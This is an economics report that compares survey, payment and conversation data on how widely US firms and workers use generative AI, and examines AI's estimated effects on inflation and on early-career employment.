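Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 people online every quarter. They define generative AI, give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and ask people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They ask a similar question about use outside work. Neither question includes a time period, so a person who uses AI once a month can reasonably answer yes.

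In May 2026, 55 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI outside work, and 62 percent used it either at work or outside it. Among workers, 45 percent used it on the job. The higher rate of use outside work supports the paper's finding that consumers are adopting AI quickly.

The respondents belong to a commercial online panel and receive a small payment, so they are not a random sample of Americans and may be unusually comfortable with technology. But Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official employment data, and their estimates of ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that recruited people from randomly chosen addresses and included some without internet access. The figures could be too low, because people may not notice AI features in software they already use.

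#### The surveys of executives

The Atlanta Fed surveys a panel of senior executives who take part without pay, and about 1,000 of them respond each month. In November 2025 the bank asked them, "Which of the following artificial intelligence technologies, if any, does your business currently use?" The options were text generation with large language models, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other". A firm counted as an AI user if its executive ticked at least one option.

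Yotzov and colleagues combined these American answers with answers to the same question in three other countries. The four-country average of 69 percent includes the US figure of 78 percent, so it doesn't independently confirm that figure. The rate was 71 percent in the UK, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia. US firms supplied only about a sixth of the responses, so the average mostly describes European firms.

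### How one economy can produce both 18 and 69 percent

In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau put AI adoption at 18 percent of firms, while Yotzov and colleagues put it at 69 percent. The simplest explanation for the gap is that one estimate counts firms and the other counts workers.

Imagine an economy with 100 firms. Ten large ones employ 70 percent of all workers, and 90 small ones of equal size employ the other 30 percent. All ten large firms use AI, and so do eight of the small ones. In total, 18 percent of firms use AI, but the share of workers at those firms is much higher:

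70 + (8 ÷ 90) × 30 ≈ 73 percent

Employment is even more concentrated in the real American economy. According to Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56.2 percent of workers. More than half of firms have fewer than five employees, so the Census Bureau's headline rate largely reflects very small businesses.

Unlike in the example, most large firms don't report using AI to the Census Bureau. Willison averaged the bureau's data from the six surveys up to October 4, 2026, and found that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI. The rate was between 21 and 24 percent in every size group below 50 employees, and was slightly higher for firms with one to four employees than for those with five to nineteen.

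Weighting explains less than the example suggests. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census results for the winter of 2025–26 by employment, the estimated adoption rate rose from 18 to 32 percent. The comparable figure reported by American executives is 78 percent, which is also weighted by employment and comes from about the same time. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18 and 78, and the other 46 must have other causes.

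Allen thought differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis were probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree. The employment-weighted figure that the Census Bureau released a month after Allen's April 2026 note makes this explanation less convincing for the two business surveys. Allen also reports that the Atlanta Fed's unweighted result is 69.4 percent. It matches the four-country average only by coincidence, and it is not an estimate of the share of all US firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 27.4 percent of the Atlanta Fed's sample, about 30 times their share of American firms.

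The difference in wording probably matters more. A list of seven technologies reminds executives of uses they might otherwise forget, and it includes robots and machine learning systems that predate ChatGPT. Only 54 percent of the American executives, weighted by employment, reported generating text with large language models. The other 24 percentage points of reported AI use come from firms that use only other technologies on the list. Some of these firms would also have answered yes to the Census Bureau's question, because its examples included machine learning.

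The Census Bureau also asks about AI use in the last two weeks, while the executives report what their firms "currently" use. Allen notes that the bureau originally designed its question to capture significant use, and businesses may still read it that way. A manager who knows that a few employees draft emails with a chatbot might well answer no. About a tenth of the bureau's respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Executives should be better informed, but they may feel pressure to present their firms as up to date.

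The survey of workers helps show which business survey comes closer to capturing everyday use. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Firms with at least one AI user must therefore have employed at least about 41 percent of workers, and probably many more, because few firms consist entirely of AI users. The Census Bureau's 32 percent is below that minimum. The comparison is slightly inexact because the survey of workers includes self-employed people without staff, but they are too few to change the result much.

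The Census Bureau's own data support this. In a supplement to the main survey, 23 percent of firms said their workers used AI for work tasks, compared with the 18 percent that used AI in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* concludes that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. Unless workers exaggerate, the standard Census question misses a good deal of informal use.

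This doesn't make 78 percent the right adoption rate. Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, the survey of workers for the share of people who use it on the job, and the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it. Carollo and colleagues' statement that many firms don't use AI at all is well supported, but it doesn't mean that most employees work in places without AI.

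The date of each survey also matters because adoption is rising fast. Timing can't explain the difference between 18 and 69 percent, since both figures come from the same winter. But in Britain the executives' rate rose from 61 to 71 percent in about nine months, so comparing the executives' result from last winter with the Census Bureau's latest 25 percent understates the gap between the surveys.

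#### Payment records and other business surveys

Ramp's index is based on payments, so it doesn't depend on respondents knowing what their firm uses. It covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment to an AI company during the month. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of these businesses paid for an AI product or service, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich 2026).

This result is the share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI, although the St. Louis Fed introduces it as the share of "all businesses." Ramp's customers chose a modern spending platform and are probably readier than most businesses to buy new software. In the same month, the Census Bureau found that about 24 percent of businesses used AI, whether or not they paid for it. Ramp's records also miss free tools, AI features built into other software, and anything a customer buys outside Ramp, so the index understates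 total use among Ramp's customers.

The highest estimates come from surveys aimed at large organizations. According to Benaich, nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey reported regular AI use in at least one business function. The 1,719 respondents were in 97 countries, and 36 percent worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so their answers are of little help in estimating adoption at a typical American firm.

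The sources agree much more closely on which industries use AI most. In late 2025 the Census Bureau found adoption rates of 37 percent in the information industry, 33 percent in professional services, 30 percent in finance, and 8 percent in hotels and restaurants. The corresponding shares of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey were 70, 62, 63 and 21 percent. The information industry, which includes software and publishing, also leads Ramp's index. Similar rankings from such different methods suggest that the surveys capture the same pattern, even though they set different thresholds for "using AI."

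### How intensively people and firms use AI

An adoption rate counts a firm where one person asks a chatbot for slogans the same as a firm whose programmers hand most of their work to AI. To test whether adoption is shallow, researchers have to measure how heavily adopters use AI.

According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy and business development, or IT. Among firms whose workers use AI for their tasks, 65 percent limit it to three or fewer kinds of task. The most common are writing, analyzing documents and looking up information.

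In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35 percent had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day. Most users therefore used it regularly, but fewer than a third used it daily. Daily use had grown at about the same pace as overall use during the year, so the share of users who used AI daily had stayed about the same.

Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours of AI use for work stayed flat per user between November 2024 and May 2026, while hours of use outside work rose mildly. The average can stay flat even as individuals use AI more, because new users often start with a few simple tasks and pull the average down. Total hours still rose as the number of users grew.

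Executives themselves are light users. Yotzov and colleagues found that 28 percent didn't use AI at all in a typical week, 41 percent used it for up to an hour, 24 percent for one to five hours and 7 percent for more than five. To calculate an average, the researchers assigned 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours to these groups:

0.28 × 0 + 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5 ≈ 1.5 hours a week

The result depends on the assumed values, especially the 7.5 hours for the group whose hours have no upper limit. Doubling that value would raise the average only to about two hours, or 5% of a 40-hour week. In a separate survey of American employees in December 2025, the average was 1.8 hours, counting those who didn't use AI as zero.

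#### The occupation and task indexes

In September, the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) presented two new indexes that show in more detail where people use AI, and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". The occupation index is the share of workers in an occupation who use generative AI for their jobs. The task index is the share of workers who use it for a task, out of all those who perform that task.

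Bick and colleagues ask for a worker's occupation and use O*NET, a government database of jobs, to find the ten most important tasks in that occupation, since asking about thousands of possible tasks would be impractical. Workers mark the tasks that are part of their job, 4.7 on average, and those who use AI then mark the ones it regularly helps with. The indexes pool four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026. They leave out tasks below the top ten, so they miss some minor uses of AI.

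More than 80 percent of occupations have an AI adoption rate above 20 percent, but only about 15 percent have a rate above 70 percent. The rate is 78.8 percent for software developers and 79.7 percent for chief executives, compared with 11.3 percent for fast food workers and 7.6 percent for receptionists. Adoption rates for individual tasks are much lower. Reading documents to gather technical information has the highest rate, at 61.3 percent, and fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a rate above 50 percent. Several physical tasks, such as driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients, have a rate of zero.

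An occupation can have high adoption even when none of its tasks does. Suppose a job has five tasks and each worker has a 30 percent chance of using AI for each one, independently of the others. The chance of using AI for at least one task is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent

In practice, some people use AI for many tasks and others for none, so the chances are not independent and the true figure for such a job would be lower. The example still shows why "four in five software developers use AI" doesn't mean AI does four-fifths of their work.

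The indexes also show that AI use varies among people in the same job. In about 40 percent of occupations, between a fifth and a half of workers use AI. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs include a task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that learning to use AI takes effort at first, but that further uses then come easily. If they are right, people who use AI should apply it to more tasks over time even if the models stop improving.

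Unlike surveys, records of chatbot conversations capture actual behavior. But AI developers usually don't know a user's occupation, which makes it hard to assign a conversation to the right kind of work. In one dataset, more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials or documents, a task that O*NET lists for occupations with only 2.4 percent of workers. Many of those users were probably preparing legal documents or research reports. Conversation records also exclude people who don't use AI, so researchers can't calculate an adoption rate from them.

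#### Light use and fast-growing revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, even though most people use AI lightly. The share of workers using generative AI rose only from 41 to 45 percent in the six months to May 2026, and the share of businesses using AI grew by about two-fifths in 11 months. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from abroad, and some of its growth comes from businesses that previously paid only a competitor, but the most likely explanation for this growth is that a small group of customers is spending far more than before.

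AI developers usually bill business customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Allen suggests that token use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could be large enough to justify AI investment, and calls for more research on it. The hours people spend using AI would not reveal this, because a programmer can spend five minutes instructing an AI agent that then works for several hours, and the AI developer charges for everything the agent does.

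Demand for computing can therefore be very strong even if, as Carollo and colleagues conclude, most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Such demand is also more fragile, because it could fall quickly if a few customers cut their spending or switched to cheaper models.

### The market share of open models

Open models are a possible source of cheaper AI. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download and run it or sell access to it. Many of the leading ones come from China. Carollo and colleagues write that the models' capabilities are advancing quickly and their market share appears to be growing, but that US adoption is still low.

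The evidence cited on the use of open models comes from four sources that seem to conflict. In a March 2026 poll by the research group Epoch AI, fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used open models. Among the businesses in Ramp's data, less than 6 percent used platforms associated with open models, though that share had risen modestly since the start of the year. But OpenRouter and Vercel, two companies that let software developers send requests to many models through one service, recorded large recent gains for open models.

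The difference is probably mainly because Epoch AI and Ramp count users, while market shares on routing platforms usually reflect the amount of use. Suppose that 5 of 100 businesses use open models and each of them processes 20 times as many tokens as each of the other 95. Open models then have 5 percent of users but 100 ÷ (100 + 95), or about 51 percent, of the tokens. If their tokens cost a tenth as much, they receive only 10 ÷ (10 + 95), or about 10 percent, of the spending.

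The customers also differ. Carollo and colleagues note that routing platforms tend to serve sophisticated, heavy users of AI. These customers can compare models for each task, and a lower price per token saves them a lot of money. A person who opens a chatbot a few times a week has little reason to look for an alternative.

Ramp's data probably also understate the use of open models. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may pay no AI provider. If it rents an open model through a large cloud company, the payment can look like any other cloud bill. A business may also use software built on an open model without knowing it, and a consumer poll would miss that kind of use too.

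Carollo and colleagues think the gains on routing platforms may be an early signal of broader adoption. Heavy users often try new technology first, and their spending matters most to developers' revenue. But they can switch between models unusually easily, so their choices may be a poor guide to what most firms will do. A sustained rise in the Ramp figure would be better evidence that open models are spreading to ordinary businesses.

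## Effects on prices and inflation

Carollo and colleagues judge that prices of software and of data center inputs such as memory chips have risen enough to boost headline inflation. They think some input prices may rise further for a time. They do not estimate the size of the boost to inflation in their introduction. Most estimates by other economists for 2026 are between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage point, but a good part of that may come from the way statisticians measure software.

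### How a price rise adds to inflation

The United States has two main measures of consumer prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the consumer price index (CPI), and BEA publishes the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve uses for its 2 percent inflation target. Each index has a headline version and a core version, which leaves out food and energy. Rugaber (2026), in *Inflation remains uncomfortably high despite a retreat in gas prices*, reported PCE inflation of 3.8 percent and core PCE inflation of 3.3 percent in the year to October 2026.

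An item's contribution to inflation depends on its weight, which is its share of the spending that the index covers:

Contribution ≈ weight × price change

An item with a weight of 0.5 percent that rises 20 percent adds 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 percentage point.

Many of the items that AI demand affects most have small weights in the consumer price index. *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that computer prices rose nearly 10 percent in the year to September. But computers and related devices have a weight of only 0.32 percent in the index, according to the BLS release for October, *Consumer Price Index* (2026), so they added about 0.03 percentage point to inflation. Gasoline, which has a weight of 3 to 4 percent, rose 37.4 percent in the year to October and added more than 1 percentage point.

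### From memory chips to laptops, consoles and phones

AI machines need a lot of memory. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, according to Soto and colleagues. The two companies also dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Manufacturers can't increase output quickly, so extra demand mostly raises prices.

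Reported increases in memory prices vary with the type of memory and the starting date. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that economists at JPMorgan Chase expected some memory chips to cost as much as 400 percent more at the end of 2026 than in 2024. Economists at Goldman Sachs found that prices for some kinds of memory had risen more than tenfold since early 2025.

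O'Trakoun (2026) traces these pressures through the official price indexes in the Richmond Fed article *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*. The table combines O'Trakoun's figures with Rugaber's figures for consumers.

| Item | Index | Price rise | Twelve months to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other electronic components | Producer prices | 26.0% | April 2026 | O'Trakoun |
| Computers and peripherals | Producer prices | 7.8% | February 2026 | O'Trakoun |
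| Computers | CPI | Nearly 10% | September 2026 | Rugaber |
| Electricity | CPI | 5.9% | May 2026 | Rugaber |
| Application software | Producer prices | 8.5% | May 2026 | O'Trakoun |
| Software and accessories | PCE | 14.5% | May 2026 | O'Trakoun |

The increase for chips and components was the largest since the series began in 1984. Computer prices rose much less, since chips are only part of a computer's cost. But even a small rise was unusual, because computers had been getting cheaper for years as chips improved.

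In June 2026, Apple raised the prices of laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent, which took one high-end MacBook from $1,699 to $1,999. On the same day, Microsoft announced that its Xbox console would cost $100 more by August. Both companies blamed memory prices. Sony, Dell and HP have also raised console or laptop prices.

In the CPI, computer prices rose 3.8 percent in August, 1.4 percent in September and 0.5 percent in October. They rose 5.8 percent over the three months, which is equivalent to the 25 percent annual rate in EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). Most of the rise came in August, so the annualized rate does not show how sharply the increases slowed.

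There is less evidence of an effect on phones. Smartphone prices rose 1.4 percent in October, a record monthly increase according to EconoTimes, but they had fallen 1.7 percent in August and were only back at their July level. Apple also launched a new iPhone in October, so memory costs may not explain the whole increase.

### Electricity

Data centers take up a growing share of new generating capacity, and utilities recover the cost of new plants and power lines from their customers. The plants and lines have also become more expensive to build. O'Trakoun reports double-digit annual price increases for switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, and a 7.3 percent rise in the price of engineering work on power projects in the year to May 2026.

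Household electricity prices rose 5.9 percent in the year to May 2026, up from an annual pace of about 2 percent in early 2025. Electricity has a CPI weight of about 2.5 percent, so the faster increase added 0.1 percentage point to headline inflation. Fuel costs and other spending on the grid also affect bills, so AI probably accounts for only part of the acceleration.

The rise then paused. Seasonally adjusted electricity prices fell 1 percent in June, and a 0.9 percent increase in October returned them to their May level. Even so, electricity may add to inflation for longer than chips do. In February, Goldman Sachs economists forecast that electricity prices would rise 6 percent a year in 2026 and 2027 and 3 percent in 2028.

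Household electricity bills don't count toward core inflation, but businesses also pay for power and can pass the cost on. Goldman Sachs put the effect of data centers' electricity use on both core and headline PCE inflation at 0.05 to 0.10 percentage point in October, according to 金融界.

### Spending out of stock market gains

Households spend part of what they gain when AI shares rise, and if producers are already near capacity, some of that spending raises prices instead of output. This can raise the prices of things that have little to do with AI, such as restaurant meals and flights.

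In *Quantifying the AI hit to US inflation*, Shenfeld and Lao (2026) estimated for the bank CIBC that household spending out of gains in AI companies' share prices added about 0.2 percentage point to GDP growth in each of 2024 and 2025. They expected a similar amount in 2026. They calculated how much of the rise in share prices came from AI companies and used Federal Reserve research on how much households spend out of such gains.

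They then added the effect of AI investment, after subtracting imports. Together, the two effects raised the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can produce at normal capacity, by about 1.3 percentage points in 2026. Shenfeld and Lao assume that each point adds 0.1 percentage point to annual inflation:

1.3 × 0.1 = 0.13 percentage point

The result depends as much on the rule of thumb as on the data, because doubling the rule would double the result. The estimate of extra demand is also somewhat high. In Furman's simulation, which allows for higher interest rates, the buildout and the stock boom had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Under the same rule, that adds only 0.06 percentage point to inflation. The fall in AI share prices since October should weaken this effect further.

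### Software prices and the problem of quality

Software is the hardest of these items to measure. Suppose a program's price rises from $100 to $120 because it now includes an AI assistant that buyers value at $15. Adjusted for quality, the price has risen by only $5, or 5 percent, but if statisticians count the whole increase as inflation, they record 20 percent.

The problem has already arisen. In January 2025, Microsoft raised the price of its consumer Microsoft 365 subscription for the first time since 2013, citing the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot.

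BLS uses a matched-model method, which tracks the price of the same product from month to month. This worked reasonably well when companies sold software in separate versions. A new version usually pushed down the price of the old one, and the size of the discount indicated what the new features were worth. Subscription providers update every customer's software, so no old version stays on sale at a discount. Statisticians can instead use hedonic adjustment, which estimates the value of features by comparing the prices of products that have them with the prices of products that don't, but BLS does not use this method for software.

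Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve Board note, examine the consequences. Prices in this PCE category had fallen by an average of 5.3 percent a year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026, they rose at an annualized rate of 73.1 percent, or about 20 percent in four months. For changes this large, multiplying the weight by the percentage change overstates the contribution, so the authors use a logarithm. With a weight of 1.2 percent in core PCE, the result is:

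1.2 × ln(1.731) ≈ 0.66 percentage point

Annualized core PCE inflation was 4.4 percent over the same months, so this small category accounted for about 15 percent of it. Carollo and colleagues' price figures end in March 2026, when the surge was at its peak.

The category's weight in the core CPI is 0.035 percent, about a thirty-fourth of its PCE weight, so the same surge added only 0.02 percentage point to core CPI inflation. BLS bases its weights on what households report spending, while BEA starts from what businesses report selling to individuals. The PCE weight could be too high if businesses include programs that people buy mainly for work, and the CPI weight could be too low if households forget purchases.

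#### How much of the surge was software?

BEA takes its PCE price index for this category from a CPI category that also includes flash drives and blank discs, which the PCE category excludes. Barbarino and colleagues checked online shops and found that prices of popular flash drives had risen 69 percent since November 2025, while blank disc prices had barely changed on average. A surge in memory prices can therefore make software prices appear to surge in the PCE index.

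The authors calculate that removing storage media would cut the category's contribution by up to a quarter, but they do not increase the weight on software to fill the gap. With that adjustment, removing storage media would not lower the contribution, because by their own figures software prices alone rose at an annualized rate of 74.3 percent, slightly more than the whole category.

That figure depends on giving flash drives and three kinds of disc equal weight. If flash drives made up all the storage media in the sample, and media had the 30 percent weight that the authors estimate with a statistical model, flash drives would explain the entire 20 percent rise:

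0.30 × 69 ≈ 21 percent

In that case, software would not have become more expensive. BLS doesn't publish the composition of its sample, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase was real. The 8.5 percent rise in producer prices for application software suggests that at least some of it was.

#### An attempt to adjust for quality

Barbarino and colleagues estimated how much AI software had improved by comparing successive OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models using 117 benchmark results. The average improvement over roughly the same four months was 39.4 percent. They assumed that only part of this improvement reached consumer software, since most people don't use a spreadsheet for advanced mathematics.

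If a quarter did, software quality improved by 9.85 percent in four months, or 32.6 percent at an annualized rate. They divide the measured price rise by the improvement in quality:

1.743 ÷ 1.326 ≈ 1.314

The quality-adjusted price of software then rose about 31 percent instead of 74 percent. The table shows what different assumptions imply for the whole category.

| Assumption | Annualized price change in the category | Contribution to core PCE inflation |
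|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 73.1% | 0.66 point |
| Without storage media | 52.0% | 0.50 point |
| Without storage media, a quarter of AI improvement reaches software | 22.0% | 0.24 point |
| Without storage media, half of AI improvement reaches software | 1.1% | 0.01 point |
| Prices follow their long-term trend | −5.3% | −0.07 point |

The authors conclude that measurement error may account for between a quarter and well over half of the category's contribution. The direction of the error is plausible, but its size is mostly an assumption. A model that scores 39 percent higher on tests is not necessarily worth 39 percent more to someone who uses it to write letters, and a customer who never wanted an AI assistant gets little for the extra money. Customers may also use AI features more under a flat-fee subscription. If the provider raises the fee to cover this, part of the apparent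 inflation is payment for more use.

The price of AI itself raises the same difficulty. Soto and colleagues point out that a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for a task. If one model costs $1 per million tokens and needs 10 million, the task costs $10. If a better model costs $3 per million but needs only 2 million, the task costs $6, which is 40 percent less even though the price per token is three times as high.

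### Estimates of the total effect

In May 2026, a Goldman Sachs economist calculated that AI had added 0.3 percentage point to core PCE inflation over the previous year but only 0.1 point to core CPI inflation, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Megan Peters, another economist at the bank, estimated the effect on core PCE inflation at about 0.2 point and expected it to reach 0.5 point by the end of the year, according to the Star-Telegram's *Why Goldman Sachs sees an AI inflation problem for Americans*.

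By October, Goldman's estimate was 0.45 percentage point. 金融界 breaks this down into about 0.20 from software and accessories, 0.15 from consumer electronics over the coming year, 0.05 to 0.10 from electricity and 0.05 from industrial metals. Goldman's economists regarded only about half of the total as a real effect and the rest as measurement error, most of it in software. They had not found a similar effect on construction workers' wages in the states with the most data center building.

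Shenfeld and Lao reached a similar total for AI's contribution to headline PCE inflation in 2026, about 0.4 percentage point, by a different method. They compared the recent contributions of computers, software and electricity with their averages from 1991 to 2019 and attributed the whole difference, about 0.3 point, to AI. They then added the 0.13 point from extra demand. The comparison captures software's shift from lowering inflation to raising it, but it also attributes to AI any effect of tariffs, fuel costs or mismeasurement on those items.

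Livewire Markets' *The tech boom is boosting US inflation* attributes 0.3 percentage point of core inflation to technology, including 0.2 from software. It puts the total at between 0.1 and 0.2 if the Federal Reserve Board note is right about measurement error. It also notes that prices have risen unusually fast across technology products, so better measurement of software would not remove the whole effect.

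Comparison with other countries also suggests the US figures are too high. Memory chips trade on a world market, yet Peters estimated an average effect of only 0.1 percentage point in Canada, Australia, Europe, the UK and Japan. Most of the gap comes from the large weight of software and accessories in the US PCE index. In Britain, software prices rose a record 20 percent in one quarter of 2025, but this added less than 0.04 percentage point to core inflation.

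The evidence therefore supports Carollo and colleagues' claim that AI has raised headline inflation. The real effect is perhaps 0.2 percentage point, and the effect on the published PCE figures is larger. But AI is not the main reason inflation exceeds the Fed's target. In September, Goldman Sachs estimated that tariffs were adding 2.4 percentage points to core goods inflation, compared with about 1 point from software and accessories. Core goods make up a little under a quarter of core PCE, so tariffs were adding roughly 0.6 point to core inflation, and software and accessories roughly 0.2 point.

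### One-time price rises and lasting inflation

If a laptop's price rises from $1,000 to $1,200 and stays there, the increase adds to annual inflation for only twelve months, though buyers keep paying the extra $200. AI demand can keep adding to inflation only if it keeps pushing prices up.

For this reason, Goldman expects AI's contribution to core PCE inflation to fall from 0.5 percentage point at the end of 2026 to 0.1 a year later, even if chips remain expensive. Shenfeld and Lao also think the peak effect on inflation may have passed by 2027. Even if the largest hyperscalers raised their spending to $1 trillion in 2027, the increase would be smaller than in 2026.

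The latest monthly data fit this view. The CPI for software and accessories fell 2.2 percent in August, rose 0.4 percent in September and fell 1.5 percent in October, and computer prices rose more slowly. Annual rates will take longer to come down because they still include the increases from early 2026. Goldman also expected BEA to revise the weight of software and accessories at the end of September, which could change the category's measured contribution to inflation even if retail prices stayed the same.

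A temporary price rise can still lead to lasting inflation if workers seek higher wages to keep up and firms raise other prices to pay for them. This is more likely after repeated shocks. US inflation has been above target for more than five years, and chip and electricity prices rose after tariffs and the war with Iran had already pushed prices up. Abiel Reinhart, an economist at J.P. Morgan, told Rugaber that officials could tolerate one or two such shocks but would worry more about a sustained series.

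### Whether higher productivity will lower inflation

AI could eventually push prices down instead. If it lets firms produce the same output with less labor and fewer materials, their costs fall, and competition pushes them to charge less. If wages rise 4 percent a year and labor productivity rises 2 percent, labor costs per unit of output rise about 2 percent. If productivity growth increases to 3 percent and wage growth stays the same, those costs rise only about 1 percent.

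This argument holds only if the savings, net of the cost of the AI, are large across the economy. Firms must also face enough competition that they pass the savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit, and wages must not rise by as much as productivity. Demand must also not grow faster than the economy's capacity to produce.

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because labor and materials add less to their costs. BEA's *AI’s Relationship With Costs and Prices* explains that firms in competitive markets would probably pass such savings on to customers. But this correlation does not establish that AI lowered prices, because industries that adopt AI early, such as software and information services, may differ from others in ways that also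 affect prices.

The main dispute is about timing. Builders pay for chips and electricity before a data center opens, and firms then need time to find savings. Households can spend their stock market gains even sooner, before the productivity growth that investors expect has happened. The Minneapolis Fed judged in August 2026 that lower inflation from AI was possible but not yet evident. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, expects AI to reduce inflation over time.

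The savings would have to be substantial to offset the current effect. In the earlier example of a tenth of workers saving 5 percent of their time, productivity growth rose by a quarter of a percentage point a year for two years. If that gain were passed fully into prices, it would lower inflation by the same amount. That is a little over half of the 0.45-point effect that Goldman estimated in October, and enough to cancel the part that Goldman considers real. Shenfeld and Lao also note that if the Fed raises interest rates to fight the inflation that AI investment causes now, it could slow that investment and delay the savings.

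## Effects on employment

If AI eventually lowers firms' costs, much of the saving will come from doing the same work with fewer hours of labor. Carollo and colleagues find only "small and somewhat mixed" effects so far, with some impact on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They think most of the transition is probably still ahead, but today's employment data can't confirm that forecast. Studies of particular groups fit this reading fairly well, but they provide much better evidence about which workers have fared worse than about whether AI is the cause.

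### Exposure to AI and use of AI

Most of these studies rely on AI exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do or aid the tasks of an occupation, whether or not anyone in it uses AI. A common measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, judge tasks from the O*NET database. In the version that many researchers use, a task scores 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It scores 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average for its tasks. If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, two score 0.5 and four score 0, its exposure is:

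(4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.5

Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* gives teaching as an example of a job in which AI can do some tasks, such as drafting lesson plans, but not others, such as managing a classroom.

A high score does not mean that AI will replace the worker. Someone who finishes tasks twice as fast may lose work or gain it, depending on how much demand rises when the price falls.

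Exposure can also differ greatly from use. Receptionists have relatively high exposure, but Bick and colleagues found that few of them use generative AI for their jobs. Neither measure shows how many receptionists AI has replaced, because an employer can install an automated phone system that no receptionist uses.

The Anthropic Economic Index measures use more directly. It matches conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to O*NET tasks and classifies them by whether the user hands the task over (automation) or works on it with the model (complementary use). However, it covers only one company's product.

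Crane, who also co-wrote the November paper, and Soto checked how well the two measures agree in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026). They took the most exposed occupations under each measure, covering about 20 percent of employment, and found that only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other. Two studies of "highly exposed workers" can therefore describe quite different people. Crane and Soto also point out that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the model had little basis for judging what such systems could do.

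### Layoffs, hiring, tasks and pay

Suppose a company has 100 customer service workers, and 20 of them leave each year. If AI lets the company manage with 90, it can hire 10 replacements instead of 20 and lay off nobody. Employment falls by 10 percent and hiring falls by half, but a study of layoffs would detect neither change. Job seekers, many of them young, lose out.

The company could also keep all 100 workers and give them different tasks, which a study of headcount would miss. Or it could keep the workers and the tasks but offer smaller raises, which would show up only in pay data. A finding of "no effect" therefore applies only to the outcome the researchers measured.

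### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence of an effect comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). They use records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and follow each group from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

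Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent. In the three least exposed groups, it rose by about 10 percent. The headline figure compares the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 − 1 ≈ −19 percent

Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

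The 19 percent shortfall measures employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, so it can exceed the share of jobs lost. If 100 young people worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and 10 moved from the first group to the second, the calculation would give 90 ÷ 110 − 1, an 18 percent shortfall, although all 200 would still have work. Something similar happened in the ADP data, where growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9 percent. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, so young workers still did worse than older workers.

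On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. That is slower growth than the headline figures suggest, because the 13 percent decline reported in the study's first version, in August 2025, came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap to hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Layoffs therefore don't explain the gap in this sample. But the researchers also cite a California study of unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates.

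When they compare occupations by automation, complementary use and overall use of Claude at once, they also find that only automation is associated with a significant fall in young workers' employment. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation, a typical difference between occupations, is associated with a decline of about 10 percent for workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 percent for those aged 26 to 30. For workers over 40, the decline is less than 1 percent, and complementary use is associated with slightly faster employment growth.

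#### Whether the payroll data represent the country

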